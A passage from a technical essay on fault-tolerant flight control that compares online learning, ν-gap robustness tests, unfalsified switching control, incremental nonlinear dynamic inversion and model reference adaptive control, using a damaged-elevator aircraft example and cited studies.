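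Over the other 36 runs, the mean squared tracking error was 0.204 for the baseline alone, 0.122 with the frozen network and 0.0044 with a network that kept learning. A network that learned very slowly averaged 0.71, worse than no learning at all, and one that learned fast without a cap on the size of its updates averaged 19.3. These averages exclude every run in which the frozen network diverged, so they don't show how well online learning works in those harder runs. A classical linear adaptive controller did nearly as well as the best network, with an error of 0.0062.

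The experiment is good evidence that a model with a near-perfect fit can fail outside the range it was trained on. It is weaker evidence that deployment itself causes the failure, because any controller that followed the larger reference would have taken the plant out of that range. No component failed in any run, and the experiment tested the identification error only mildly. The simulated noise is independent from one sample to the next, so it does not affect the input of the same step, whereas the bias that Lippi describes would need disturbances that persist, such as gusts.

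### Measuring how different two plants are in feedback

Plants that behave alike without feedback can behave differently with it, and the reverse also happens. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* uses an example from Åström and Murray's textbook. Without feedback, the output of 100/(s+1) settles after a step input, while that of 100/(s−1) grows without limit. With unit feedback, their closed-loop poles are −101 and −99, so the two plants behave almost identically. A third plant, 100/((s+1)(0.025s+1)²), behaves much like the first without feedback but is unstable with it.

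The ν-gap, or Vinnicombe metric, measures the difference that matters in feedback. Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, define it for plants with one input and one output as the largest value, over all frequencies, of

|P − P′| / √((1 + |P|²)(1 + |P′|²))

This applies if the two frequency responses pass a further test, which counts how many times a certain curve winds around a critical point. If they fail, the gap is 1. In the textbook example, the gap is 0.02 between the first two plants and about 0.89 between the first and third.

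The gap has a companion quantity, the stability margin of a loop, which also lies between 0 and 1. The margin is zero if the loop is unstable. Otherwise, it is the inverse of the largest amplification from disturbances at the controller's input and output to the plant's input and output. It is a theorem that the gap between model and plant is at most β if and only if every controller whose margin on the model exceeds β also stabilises the plant.

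For Anderson's P₁ and P₂, the gap is 0.085. A gain of 1 has a margin of 0.71 on the model, which is larger than the gap, so the theorem guarantees that it stabilises the plant. A gain of 100 has a margin of only 0.01, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Including the 0.02-second lag raises the gap to 0.10, and the guarantee then covers gains up to just under 10. The true limit is 67, so the theorem is quite conservative here.

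A designer can use the same calculation to check which failures a fixed controller would survive. The gap between the aircraft with an intact elevator, 20/(s−1), and with a torn one, 5/(s−1), is 0.6. The original gain of 0.15 has a margin of only 0.10. A gain of 1 has a margin of 0.67, which exceeds the gap, so it would keep the aircraft stable after the failure without any learning. However, it would also make the undamaged aircraft's control loop nearly ten times faster, and so more exposed to unmodelled lags. The gap and margins also depend on the units of elevator angle and pitch rate, so the designer has to scale these sensibly first.

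Guerrero and colleagues estimate the gap between a plant and its model from experiments, without identifying the plant. They apply the same input to both, compare the outputs frequency by frequency, and concentrate the next input at the frequencies where the difference matters most. In simulations of gas turbines, the estimate closely matched the gap calculated from the known equations. The crew of a newly damaged aircraft can't meet the requirements, because the method needs repeated experiments on a linear plant that doesn't change, and the analysis assumes each experiment starts from rest.

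### Changing the controller in small steps

If the model is reliable only for loops like the present one, the controller can change a little at a time. *Safe adaptive controller changes based on reference model adjustments* (Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson, 2003) gives a test for whether a change is small enough. The distance between the old and new controllers is calculated at each frequency with the same formula as the ν-gap. If this distance is smaller than the present loop's margin at every frequency, and a winding test similar to the ν-gap's holds, the new loop is stable and its margin is at least the old margin minus the distance.

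Anderson's plant with both lags has a margin of 0.66 when it runs at a gain of 1. A jump to a gain of 100 fails the test because its distance, 0.70, exceeds that margin, but a change to about 15 passes. From there, the next permitted change is to about 30. No number of further steps can reach the unstable region above 67.

This calculation uses the true plant, which is unknown in practice. Lecchini and colleagues therefore compute the margin from a model fitted in closed loop and subtract a known bound on the model's error. They move towards the desired closed loop in stages and identify the plant again when no permitted steps remain.

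This approach can still work after a partial failure. If the elevator loses half its effectiveness, G is 10 and the old gain of 0.15 barely stabilises the aircraft. The right gain is now 0.3. If the margin is known exactly, the rule permits a change to 0.2 and then another to 0.3. But if G falls to 5, the old loop is unstable and its margin is zero. The rule then permits no change, including the change to 0.6 that would save the aircraft. I think this is the most serious limit of the approach.

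The windsurfing method applies the same caution to bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the loop responds. In *A new approach to adaptive robust control*, Lee, Anderson and colleagues start with a model of a stable plant and a robust controller that already stabilises it, then progressively widen the bandwidth. Kosut (2001), who helped develop the method, describes learning as a cycle of observing, building a model and testing the model by using it.

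Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson (2004), in *The Windsurfer Approach to Iterative Control and Identification Using an H∞ Algorithm*, set out a version with explicit stopping rules. The algorithm raises the bandwidth by 10% at a time while the closed loops of model and plant behave similarly. When the mismatch between them grows too large, it discards the latest controller and identifies the plant again. On a simulated robot arm, the bandwidth rose from 0.1 to 11.2 radians per second, which takes about 50 steps of 10%, with new identifications at 1.0 and 8.2. An earlier design had reached 12 radians per second, but its largest closed-loop mismatch was 2.15, compared with 0.26 for the new one.

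A damaged aircraft may not have time for 50 steps, and it may not have a safe gain to start from. A stable plant can start cautiously at a very low gain, but the aircraft with a torn elevator diverges at any gain below 0.2.

*UQ-ACE* (2026) searches for the smallest change in a controller's parameters that meets the performance specifications. It screens each candidate for stability, allowing for uncertainty in the data recorded under earlier controllers. If a component then fails, those data still describe the healthy plant.

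### Testing a controller before using it

Another approach is to test a new controller on data from the current loop. Dehghani, Anderson and Kennedy, in *Practical Novel Tests for Ensuring Safe Adaptive Control* (2008), apply a step to the current loop and pass the measured input and output through a filter built from the new controller. By construction, the filtered signal responds to very fast changes with a gain of 1. If it settles at a negative value after the step, the transfer function from the step to the filtered signal must cross zero in between, and that zero would be an unstable pole of the new loop.

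In one example, a redesign meant to raise the bandwidth from 2.0 to 2.1 radians per second would have destabilised the plant. In a step test, the signal settled at −0.07, which exposed the problem before anyone connected the new controller. A positive value does not prove stability, so a second candidate also needed a frequency-response test, but only up to 0.69 radians per second. These tests need no model of the plant, but they do need a controller that already stabilises it and enough time for the step response to settle.

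Unfalsified control drops the requirement that the present controller be stabilising. Safonov and Tsao (1997), in *The unfalsified control concept and learning*, proposed using past data to eliminate controllers that are inconsistent with the performance objectives, possibly before they ever enter the loop. For each candidate C, the method computes a fictitious reference r̃ = C⁻¹u + y, the command that would have produced exactly the recorded input u and output y if C had been running. A common cost is the largest value so far of

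(‖u‖² + ‖r̃ − y‖²) / (‖r̃‖² + α)

where ‖·‖² is a signal's accumulated square and α is a small positive constant. The system switches when another candidate's cost is lower than the present one's by a set amount.

Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, show how an adaptive algorithm can switch from a stabilising controller to a destabilising one. Their plant is 1/(s−1), with candidate gains of 2, which stabilises it, and 0.5, which does not. While the gain of 2 is in use, the fictitious reference for 0.5 is 4r − 3y. This signal and the cost both stay bounded, so the data need not reveal that a gain of 0.5 is destabilising until that gain is used. In simulation, the algorithm switched from 2 to 0.5. With at least five seconds between switches and an initial state of 120, the gain of 0.5 stayed in use for 35 seconds and the plant's input reached 1.2 million.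 The algorithm eventually returned to the gain of 2, as the theory guarantees.

The usual cost also gives too much weight to old data after a failure. A candidate that suited the healthy aircraft badly keeps its high cost even if it is now the right choice. A candidate that performed well for an hour before the failure keeps a low cost through the first seconds of bad data. Battistelli, Hespanha and colleagues (2013), in *Model-Free Adaptive Switching Control of Time-Varying Plants*, discard old records when these no longer matter for stability. They prove that the signals remain bounded if the plant changes slowly or rarely and, at every moment, at least one candidate could stabilise it. Bounded signals can still be large enough to break a wing.

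### Switching among stored models

Multiple-model control, which picks the stored model that best fits recent data, can need many models. An earlier study, from which Dehghani and colleagues take their example, used 441 models to cover two unknown parameters. At the same spacing, a third parameter would require 9,261. Even a close fit doesn't guarantee that the selected controller will work, because that controller may differ greatly from the one in use when the data were collected.

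Battistelli, Mosca and Tesi, in *Dealing with plant variations in multi-model unfalsified switching control*, combine stored models with unfalsified control and choose the length of the memory as the plant changes. Their stability guarantee again requires that, at every moment, at least one candidate controller can stabilise the plant. A designer can provide such a controller for a foreseen failure, but for an unforeseen one must assume that the damage leaves a plant that one of the candidates can stabilise.

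In *Using the Unfalsified Control Concept to achieve Fault Tolerance* (2008), Ingimundarson and Sánchez Peña tested how a bank of controllers handled faults in a fuel cell's air supply. They used simulation because the faults could have ruined the equipment. The bank had one normal controller and two backups. Their strategy assumes that at least one controller in the bank can handle each fault, but allows for the possibility that the data haven't ruled out every unsuitable controller by the time it switches. When the data rule out a controller, the strategy also rules out the faults that controller was meant to handle, then picks the controller that covers most of the remaining faults. The compressor motor was the only actuator, and severe actuator faults generally pushed every controller past its alarm limits. When that happens, the strategy can only start backup equipment or shut the system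 down.

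## Incremental inversion: using measured acceleration in place of a model

The methods described so far need either a model that fits the damaged plant or a stored controller that suits it. Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), a control law from the late 1990s, needs much less. It computes a change of input from measured acceleration and an estimate of control effectiveness. If damage changes the forces on an aircraft, the measured acceleration changes too, and the controller can correct for this without identifying the cause.

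### From dynamic inversion to the incremental form

Ordinary nonlinear dynamic inversion (NDI) starts from the acceleration the designer wants and solves a model for the input that would produce it. For a plant dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)·u and a wanted acceleration ν, this gives

u = Ĝ(x)⁻¹·(ν − f̂(x))

where the hats mark estimates. If both estimates are exact, f cancels and dx/dt = ν, however nonlinear the plant is. For the one-state aircraft with ν = −2q, the law is δ = (−2q − q)/20 = −0.15·q. This is the fixed controller from the first section, so it also fails when the elevator tears.

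In a real aircraft, f̂ is the hard part because it has to describe every aerodynamic force at every speed and attitude. *Robust Stability and Performance Analysis of Incremental Dynamic-Inversion-Based Flight Control Laws* (Pollack and van Kampen, 2023) points out that the aerodynamic database can grow very large, and that engineers know the forces least well where those forces are nonlinear. Damage to the aircraft also makes the database wrong.

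INDI starts from the incremental model instead. With the subscript 0 for values at the previous sample, and d for disturbances,

dx/dt ≈ (dx/dt)₀ + F·(x − x₀) + G·(u − u₀) + (d − d₀)

The usual derivation drops the F term, because in a hundredth of a second the state hardly moves while the input can jump. It also drops the change in the disturbance. Setting the left side to ν and solving for u gives

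u = u₀ + Ĝ⁻¹·(ν − (dx/dt)₀)

The measured acceleration replaces f̂. It already includes the effects of the aerodynamic forces and any steady disturbance, so neither needs a model. The controller still needs Ĝ to calculate how far the elevator must move to close the gap between the actual and desired acceleration.

Suppose the elevator tears while q is 10 degrees per second, so that G falls from 20 to 5 and Ĝ stays at 20. If measurements are perfect and taken 100 times a second, and the elevator moves instantly, the pitch rate rises to 10.03 during the first sample. The controller then measures a positive pitch acceleration when it should be negative, adds 1.1 degrees of elevator, and the pitch rate starts to fall. With the fixed gain of 0.15, the same failure would have broken the wing.

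No parameter changed in this example, so INDI with a fixed Ĝ is not an online-learning controller. It becomes one when an estimator such as RLS updates Ĝ during flight.

### How wrong the effectiveness can be

Let e be the gap ν − dq/dt. If ν and the other forces hardly change within a sample, the new acceleration is the old one plus (G/Ĝ)·e, so each step multiplies the gap by 1 − G/Ĝ. The gap shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

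0 < G/Ĝ < 2

| Situation | G/Ĝ | Factor per step | Gap after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact estimate | 1 | 0 | none |
| Torn elevator | 0.25 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 80% loss | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Complete loss | 0 | 1 | unchanged |
| Estimate at 40% of the true value | 2.5 | −1.5 | 58 times larger |
| Reversed sign | −1 | 2 | 1,024 times larger |

A partial loss of effectiveness slows the correction but never pushes the ratio out of range, whereas an estimate of G that is too low can. If an aircraft speeds up from 50 to 75 metres per second, G rises by a factor of 2.25, and an estimate made at the lower speed is no longer safe.

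This also gives online estimation of Ĝ a drawback that a fixed Ĝ doesn't have. Suppose an intermittent fault cuts G to 5 and the estimator correctly lowers Ĝ to 5. If the elevator then recovers, the ratio becomes 4 and the gap triples at every step, with alternating sign, until the estimator catches up. With Ĝ fixed at 20, the controller would have been slow during the fault, but Ĝ would have matched G again after the recovery.

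With several inputs, G and Ĝ are matrices. Chang, De Breuker and Wang (2022), in *Discrete-time Design and Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Incremental Fault-tolerant Flight Control*, give the corresponding condition:

‖I − G·Ĝ⁻¹‖ ≤ b < 1

where I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. The condition limits errors of direction as well as strength. If damage leaves the strength of two controls unchanged but rotates the direction in which they push, the norm is 2·sin(θ/2) for a rotation by θ, and the limit is 60 degrees.

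A control that works backwards violates the condition even if its effect is small. Chang and colleagues handle this case by multiplying each correction by the sign of the true effectiveness and adding a term that counters the remaining errors. Their proof assumes that the controller has the correct sign, so something else has to detect a reversal.

Schenk, Ducard and Onder (2026), in *Linear Stability Analysis of an INDI Pitch-Rate Controller under Model Mismatch*, also find that a sign error is the most dangerous mismatch. They studied the pitch-rate loop of a tilt-rotor drone, which takes off vertically and then flies on its wings. Their linear model includes the actuator's lag and the controller's filters. They checked its stability on two grids of about 3.4 million parameter combinations each. With the wrong sign, no positive controller gain made the loop stable. Errors in inertia and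 actuator lag mattered much less at the normal gain.

According to the paper's rule of thumb, a smaller estimate pushes the loop towards instability, but in its plots higher gains become allowable as the estimate shrinks towards zero. The plots are poor evidence that underestimating is safe, because the model leaves out the sampling delay, which produces the twofold limit in the calculation above.

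### What the stability proofs assume

Wang, van Kampen and colleagues (2019), in *Stability Analysis for Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Control*, object to the usual derivation because it drops the F term before choosing the input. The term is still present in the real closed loop, and it matters most for an unstable plant. They keep everything the law neglects as a perturbation and prove ultimate boundedness, with a bound that grows with the largest perturbation. For one state with ν = −K·q, the bound is about the largest perturbation divided by K. The assumptions are these:

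- The plant has the form f(x) + G(x)·u, with smooth functions. It has as many inputs as controlled outputs, and the matrix that links them is invertible.
- The derivatives of the functions that link state and input to the controlled accelerations have fixed bounds, and the state changes continuously.
- Actuators respond instantly and sensors are perfect.
- The outer gain K would stabilise the plant if the inversion were exact.
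- The perturbation stays below one fixed number in every possible state.
- The internal dynamics, meaning motion that the controlled outputs do not reveal, are input-to-state stable. They stay bounded while the outputs do, and die out if the outputs settle.

If the internal dynamics are exponentially stable only when the outputs are exactly zero, the guarantee holds only for small perturbations and initial states near equilibrium. If there is a disturbance, the proof also requires stricter conditions on the internal dynamics and bounds on the disturbance's size and change per sample. The whole disturbance then affects the internal dynamics, although only its change per sample affects the controlled outputs.

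The fixed bound on the perturbation is a stronger assumption than it looks. In the one-state example, the neglected term a·Δq is small, about −0.02·q at 100 samples a second, but it grows with q without limit, so no single number bounds it in every state. It is safer to read the theorem as a result about a limited region, and applying it requires showing separately that the aircraft stays in that region.

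Wang and colleagues treat an error in Ĝ as another perturbation, proportional to the change of input at each step. They argue that faster sampling shrinks this perturbation because the input changes less between steps. Their argument holds only if the corrections converge. At G/Ĝ = 2.5, each change of input is 1.5 times the size of the last at any sampling rate, so faster sampling makes the loop diverge sooner. The matrix condition of Chang and colleagues supplies the missing requirement for convergence.

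They also make the bound explicit. Let T be the sampling interval, V the largest change in ν per sample, R the largest neglected Taylor term, and Y the largest error in the measured acceleration. Let c be a number below 1 such that, with exact inversion, the tracking error would shrink at least by the factor c at each sample. In the long run the tracking error is at most

T·(b·V + R + (1 + b)·Y) / ((1 − b)·(1 − c))

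The printed formula multiplies the Y term by an extra b, which would make sensor errors harmless whenever Ĝ is exact. The recursion from which the formula is derived gives the version above, without the extra b.

For one state, 1 − c equals K·T, which cancels the T at the front, so fast sampling does not remove the error altogether. It helps only by reducing V and R, both of which shrink roughly in proportion to T. A gust would add its change per sample to R. Faster sampling does not reduce Y and can increase it. If a computer derives acceleration from the difference between successive gyroscope readings, each with a noise of 0.1 degrees per second, the acceleration noise is 14 degrees per second squared at 100 samples a second and 141 at 1,000.

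If K = 2, pitch acceleration is at most 20 degrees per second squared, and Y = 1, the bound for the example aircraft is 0.6 degrees per second with the elevator intact and 4.5 with it torn. A constant sensor error of 1 would shift the pitch rate by only 0.5 degrees per second in either case, so the bound is quite loose after the failure.

Wang and colleagues compared NDI and INDI in simulated turbulence, with realistic actuator lags and limits and a sampling rate of 100 Hz. When both controllers overestimated the control effectiveness by 30%, the typical roll-rate error rose from 0.39 to 1.00 degrees per second under NDI and from 0.22 to 0.31 under INDI. In a further test with 1,000 random sets of errors in aerodynamics, mass and inertia, NDI failed to follow the commands in 31 cases and INDI in none.

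### Why a late sensor is worse than a wrong model

Suppose now that the acceleration measurement arrives one sample late, while the controller still adds its correction to the latest elevator position. The gap then follows

e(k) = e(k−1) − (G/Ĝ)·e(k−2)

When the acceleration measurement is late, it does not yet reflect earlier corrections, so the controller keeps correcting for a gap that they have already closed. With an exact Ĝ and a measurement one sample late, a gap that starts at 1, 1 continues as 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and never dies out. If the measurement is two samples late, the loop diverges unless G/Ĝ is below 0.62. A controller that tolerates an 80% loss of effectiveness can therefore fail with a perfect estimate because a sensor is 20 milliseconds late.

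The remedy is to delay the elevator signal by the same amount, so that the controller adds its correction to the elevator's position at the time of the measurement. For a delay of one sample, this gives e(k) = (1 − G/Ĝ)·e(k−2), which converges over the original range but half as fast.

The problem arises in practice because few vehicles carry a sensor for angular acceleration. Most controllers differentiate the gyroscope signal and filter out the noise, and the filter adds lag. Pollack and van Kampen prove that imperfect signals can make INDI's error grow without bound under conditions where NDI's error stays finite. Passing the acceleration and control-input signals through matching filters avoids this, but matching them exactly requires complete knowledge of the delays and the control effectiveness.

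They also explain that INDI is robust to aerodynamic errors but has this weakness because it amounts to a high-gain feedback loop around the airframe. In their model of an F-16 fighter, the loop acted strongly up to about 60 radians per second, compared with 6 for ordinary inversion. High gain suppresses the slow errors that a wrong aerodynamic model causes. But a delay of 10 milliseconds shifts a signal by 3 degrees of phase at 6 radians per second and by 34 degrees at 60, so the same delay reduces INDI's stability margin far more.

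A flexible airframe causes problems in the same frequency range. The gyroscope picks up fuselage bending along with the aircraft's rotation, and the controller moves the control surfaces in response to both. If these movements are mistimed, they amplify the bending.

The F-16 study measured this trade-off. It allowed errors of 75% in one aerodynamic coefficient and 25% in control effectiveness, as well as unmodelled dynamics in the actuator and the airframe of 10% at low frequency and more than 100% above 50 radians per second. Each controller's score is its worst case over all these plants, and a score below 1 means that every plant meets the requirements. Ordinary inversion scored 2.10 and was stable for every plant, though too inaccurate for some. Basic INDI scored better, at 1.59, but was unstable for some plants.

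A matched pair of simple low-pass filters lowered the INDI score to 0.96, and a slightly more flexible pair lowered it to 0.88. Numerically optimised filters of order 66 reached only 0.86. The filters improve the score by making the loop slower. With the low-pass pair, the loop acts strongly up to 13 radians per second instead of 60. The analysis covers one flight condition and a linear model, so it does not show how the filters would perform in the violent motion after a failure.

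### Actuator lag

The twofold limit assumes that the elevator completes each movement before the next measurement. In 0.01 seconds, an elevator with a lag of 0.05 seconds completes only 18% of a requested change. If the controller adds each correction to the elevator's measured position, the factor becomes 1 − 0.18·G/Ĝ, and the upper limit on the ratio rises from 2 to about 11.

*Time-Delay Margin and Robustness of Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats the sampled loop as an equation with a time delay and reaches nearly the same figure, about 10. The paper tests its limits on a nonlinear simulation of a Cessna Citation business jet. With instant actuators, the simulated jet was unstable at a ratio of 2.04, showed a sustained oscillation at 2.00 and was stable at 1.96. With an actuator lag of 0.08 seconds, the theory predicted a limit of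 about 13.5, and the jet became stable as the ratio fell below that value.

A moderately low Ĝ even improved tracking. A ratio of 2.5 did better than an exact estimate because the stronger corrections partly made up for the slow actuator. A ratio of 0.5 did worst. Starting with a low Ĝ could also help with fault tolerance, since the controller's corrections would be faster to begin with, leaving more margin when a broken surface slows them. This approach relies on the actuator staying slow and the sensors staying on time.

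At the other end of the range, lag does harm. After an 80% loss, the factor is 0.96 rather than 0.8, and the gap needs about 0.27 seconds to shrink by 63%. An unstable aircraft diverges in the meantime. Huang and colleagues show that if deviations grow at rate a, the sampling delay must be shorter than (G/Ĝ)/a. Including the elevator's lag in the same equations gives a lower limit on the ratio:

G/Ĝ > a·(T + lag)

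The example aircraft, with a = 1, needs a ratio above 0.06. It therefore survives an 80% loss but not a 95% loss, although the idealised condition permits both. An aircraft with a = 4 needs a ratio above 0.24, so it would not survive the 80% loss either.

### Saturation and faulty sensors

A control surface can move only so far. If G falls to 2 and the elevator can deflect at most 25 degrees, it can produce at most 50 degrees per second squared of angular acceleration. A jammed surface that produces more than this in the opposite direction will rotate the aircraft whatever the control law does.

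If the controller uses the measured elevator position as u₀ while the elevator is at its stop, the command stays close to the stop, and the elevator can move back as soon as the gap changes sign. If it uses its own previous command instead, the command keeps growing. With Ĝ = 20, a steady gap of 20 degrees per second squared adds one degree per sample, so after half a second the command is 50 degrees beyond the stop, and the controller has to reverse all 50 degrees before the elevator moves.

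Actuator limits also restrict the outer gain K. In the turbulence simulations of Wang and colleagues, raising K reduced the error until K reached about 8 per second, after which the error grew because the actuators could not follow the commands. Schenk and colleagues left actuator limits out when they searched for the fastest tuning of their tilt-rotor. The resulting bandwidth was about 1,600 radians per second, although the control surface's own response falls off above 20 radians per second. They note that actuator limits, sampling and structural bending would prevent this bandwidth in practice. Their most robust tuning took about 2.5 seconds to settle, and they suggest it as a fallback after suspected damage.

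Unlike NDI, INDI also depends on the acceleration signal. Suppose the signal sticks at zero in the undamaged aircraft. The controller then adds −2q/20 to the elevator at every sample, whatever the actual acceleration. The pitch rate oscillates just over twice a second, and the swings double in size every 1.4 seconds. Starting from 10 degrees per second, the aircraft passes the wing's limit in about 1.6 seconds. The matrix condition holds throughout, because Ĝ is exact. The bound of Chang and colleagues does not help, because a stuck sensor's error grows with the motion, so Y has no fixed value.

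### Flight tests

*Control of Fully Actuated Aerial Vehicles* (Yilmaz, Turan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of inversion on a 2.95-kilogram drone whose six tilted rotors let it push sideways without leaning. Both controllers ran 500 times a second with the same gains for position and attitude, and INDI passed its acceleration and rotor signals through the same filter.

In one test, the experimenters halved the rotor force coefficient in both controllers, so the rotors were twice as strong as the controllers assumed and G/Ĝ was about 2. This is the opposite of a failed rotor, which produces less force than assumed. INDI stayed stable, as the theory with actuator lag predicts. Over ten runs, its average position error rose from 0.7 to 1.1 centimetres, while the model-based controller's rose from 25 to 40 centimetres.

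In another test, a falling weight pulled the hovering drone sideways with 4.9 newtons. The average sideways error was 0.4 centimetres with INDI and 5.5 centimetres with the model-based controller, but INDI had a larger peak pitch error, 1.8 degrees compared with 1.4.

The position errors probably overstate the advantage of INDI. The model-based controller hovered about 20 centimetres off target even with the correct coefficient. It had no integral term, which would have removed this lasting error by correcting for the accumulated offset. INDI has integral action built in, because it adds each correction to the previous input. A model-based controller with an integral term would be a fairer comparison.

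Slowing both controllers to 50 updates a second reversed the result for attitude. The average error in roll and pitch rose from 0.19 to 1.34 degrees with INDI, and fell from 0.76 to 0.26 with the model-based controller. INDI still held position better. It also did better in hover with added sensor noise, even at 31 times the normal variance, where its attitude error was 0.77 degrees and the model-based controller's was 0.98. But noise averages out over many samples, so this result is weak evidence of how INDI would handle a sensor that sticks or lags.

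None of these tests removed an actuator, but *Incremental Nonlinear Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadrotor With Complete Loss of Two Opposing Rotors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of a drone with two rotors missing. Two rotors cannot control height, roll, pitch and yaw together, so the matrix G is no longer invertible for the original outputs. The controller gives up yaw control, letting the drone spin, and uses a redefined output to keep the remaining internal dynamics stable. In a wind tunnel, the drone held its position at wind speeds above 8 metres per second, where the aerodynamic forces on a spinning drone are large and hard to model. This is strong evidence that measured acceleration can replace an aerodynamic model after severe damage. But the designers knew which rotors would be missing and chose the outputs to suit, so the test does not show that INDI would cope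 with a loss they had not planned for.

Blaha and colleagues showed in 2024 that a controller that knows almost nothing about its drone in advance can estimate all the parameters INDI needs within half a second, during a throw into the air. Aantjes, Blaha and colleagues (2026), in *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification*, added an outer loop that keeps the attitude stable despite errors in those estimates. They computed gains in advance for 30 values of motor lag, from 10 to 80 milliseconds, allowing for errors of 20% in effectiveness and 40% in lag. After the throw, the drone looks up the gains for the lag it estimated.

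In the flight tests, the motor commands were slowed artificially to imitate lags of 17 to 80 milliseconds. The estimates of effectiveness and maximum rotor speed were much too high, up to 2.3 times the bench values, and the cause was not found. The drone still flew acceptably at lags up to 40 milliseconds, though it overshot its commands. At 60 milliseconds it was hard to control, and at 80 testing stopped after one flight. Replacing the estimated effectiveness with the correct value improved control markedly.

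An effectiveness estimate 2.3 times too high gives a ratio of 0.43, well inside the idealised range, but it also makes the inner loop respond about 2.3 times more slowly. With a motor lag of 60 milliseconds, the inner loop's lag becomes about 140 milliseconds, while the outer loop still uses gains chosen for about 60 milliseconds. The thrown drone also had no faults and had half a second of free flight in which to excite each motor. An aircraft that loses a rotor close to the ground may not have that much time.

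## What stability proofs promise after a sudden change

INDI needs little estimation, but its guarantees still depend on a roughly correct estimate of control effectiveness. In classical adaptive control, the loop provably stays stable while the controller corrects its own parameters, even if they are badly wrong. The standard design is model reference adaptive control (MRAC), a form of direct adaptation in which a reference model supplies the desired response.

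### The proof for a single gain

In still air, the aircraft from the first section follows dq/dt = a·q + G·δ, and the pilot wants zero pitch rate. The reference model, dq_m/dt = −2·q_m, describes the desired response. The controller applies δ = −θ·q, where θ is the adjustable gain. The gain that would reproduce the model exactly is θ* = (a + 2)/G, which is 0.15 with the elevator intact and 0.6 with it torn. The proof requires this value to exist, but the designer doesn't have to know it.

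Write e = q − q_m for the tracking error and θ̃ = θ − θ* for the error in the gain. Subtracting the model from the plant gives

de/dt = −2e − G·θ̃·q

The proof combines the two errors into a Lyapunov function, a number V that is zero only when both errors are zero and positive otherwise:

V = e² + |G|·θ̃²/γ

Here γ is the adaptation gain, a positive number that the designer chooses. While the plant stays constant, so does θ*, and the rate of change of V is

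dV/dt = −4e² − 2G·θ̃·e·q + (2|G|/γ)·θ̃·dθ/dt

The first term can only reduce V. The second can have either sign, and it contains the unknown θ̃. The designer therefore picks an adaptation law that makes the third term cancel it:

dθ/dt = γ·sign(G)·e·q

This leaves dV/dt = −4e², so V never rises above its starting value, and e and θ̃ stay bounded. The pitch rate q = e + q_m is therefore bounded too, and so is de/dt. Integrating dV/dt shows that the integral of e² over time is at most a quarter of the initial V. By Barbalat's lemma, a signal whose square has a finite integral and whose rate of change is bounded must tend to zero, so the tracking error does too.

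The gain θ need not converge to θ*. Adaptation stops once e is zero, even if θ still differs from θ*, unless persistent excitation makes the remaining error in θ keep showing up in e.

### How a failure enters the proof

A sudden failure changes θ* in an instant. The pitch rate cannot jump, but θ̃ does, and V jumps with it. The proof then starts again from the new V. Since e² can never exceed V, the peak error after the failure satisfies

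|e| ≤ √(e₀² + |G|·θ̃²/γ)

where e₀ is the tracking error at the moment of failure, and G and θ̃ take their new values. For e₀ = 0, G = 1 and θ̃ = 2, the bound is 2 at γ = 1 and 0.2 at γ = 100.

When the elevator tears, the gain θ is 0.15 and should be 0.6, so θ̃ is −0.45. With γ = 0.01, the bound on the error is 10.1 degrees per second. If the aircraft was pitching at the intended 10 degrees per second, the pitch rate can reach at most about 20, the rate at which the wing breaks. When the equations are solved numerically, the pitch rate peaks at only 10.4, and the gain rises to about 0.58 and stays there because the motion has died out.

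This bound is more useful than a proof of boundedness alone, because an engineer can compute it in advance and compare it with the wing's limit. But computing it requires a worst case for both G and θ̃, so the engineer must know something about how bad the failure can be.

### Why γ cannot simply be raised

Fast adaptation produces high-frequency oscillations, which can excite dynamics that the model omits, as Nguyen explains in *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain*. This is the objection to using the largest possible γ, even though the formula seems to favour it.

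For a plant with a = 0 and G = 1, the correct gain is 2. When a constant command holds the output near 1, small deviations follow s² + 2s + γ = 0. At γ = 1 they die out without oscillating. At γ = 100 the loop is still stable, as the proof guarantees, but the deviations oscillate at 10 radians per second with a damping ratio of only 0.1.

Now give the actuator a lag of 0.1 seconds. The equation becomes

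0.1s³ + s² + 2s + γ = 0

and the loop is stable only for γ below 20. At γ = 100 the oscillation doubles in size about every 0.4 seconds. The cancellation in the proof no longer works, because the correction now reaches the plant late.

The limit on γ also depends on the command. If the output is held near 2 instead of 1, the adaptation loop becomes four times as strong and the limit falls to 5. An adaptive controller therefore has no single stability margin that an engineer can measure once and certify. *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) notes that the usual gain and phase margins do not apply to such controllers, and Nguyen calls the lack of a standard replacement a barrier to certification.

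Even without any lag, a high γ loosens the bound on the gain error if the tracking error is not zero at the moment of failure. The same Lyapunov function then limits the gain error only to √(θ̃² + γ·e₀²/|G|). With θ̃ = 2, e₀ = 1 and G = 1, this limit is 2.2 at γ = 1 and 10.2 at γ = 100.

### Rohrs' counterexample

In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT published an example in which standard adaptive controllers became unstable because of dynamics that most engineers would have left out of the model. The controller is designed for a first-order plant, 2/(s+1), and is meant to make it respond like 3/(s+3), which requires a feedback gain of 1. The true plant has an additional factor of 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which hardly affects slow motions. With a fixed feedback gain, the true loop is stable up to a gain of 17.0, so the design seems to have a large stability margin.

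Rohrs and colleagues gave an adaptive controller the command 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t), and its gains drifted until the loop became unstable. A constant command with a small sinusoidal disturbance had the same effect more slowly. The researchers concluded that engineers could not use the adaptive algorithms of the time with confidence on real plants.

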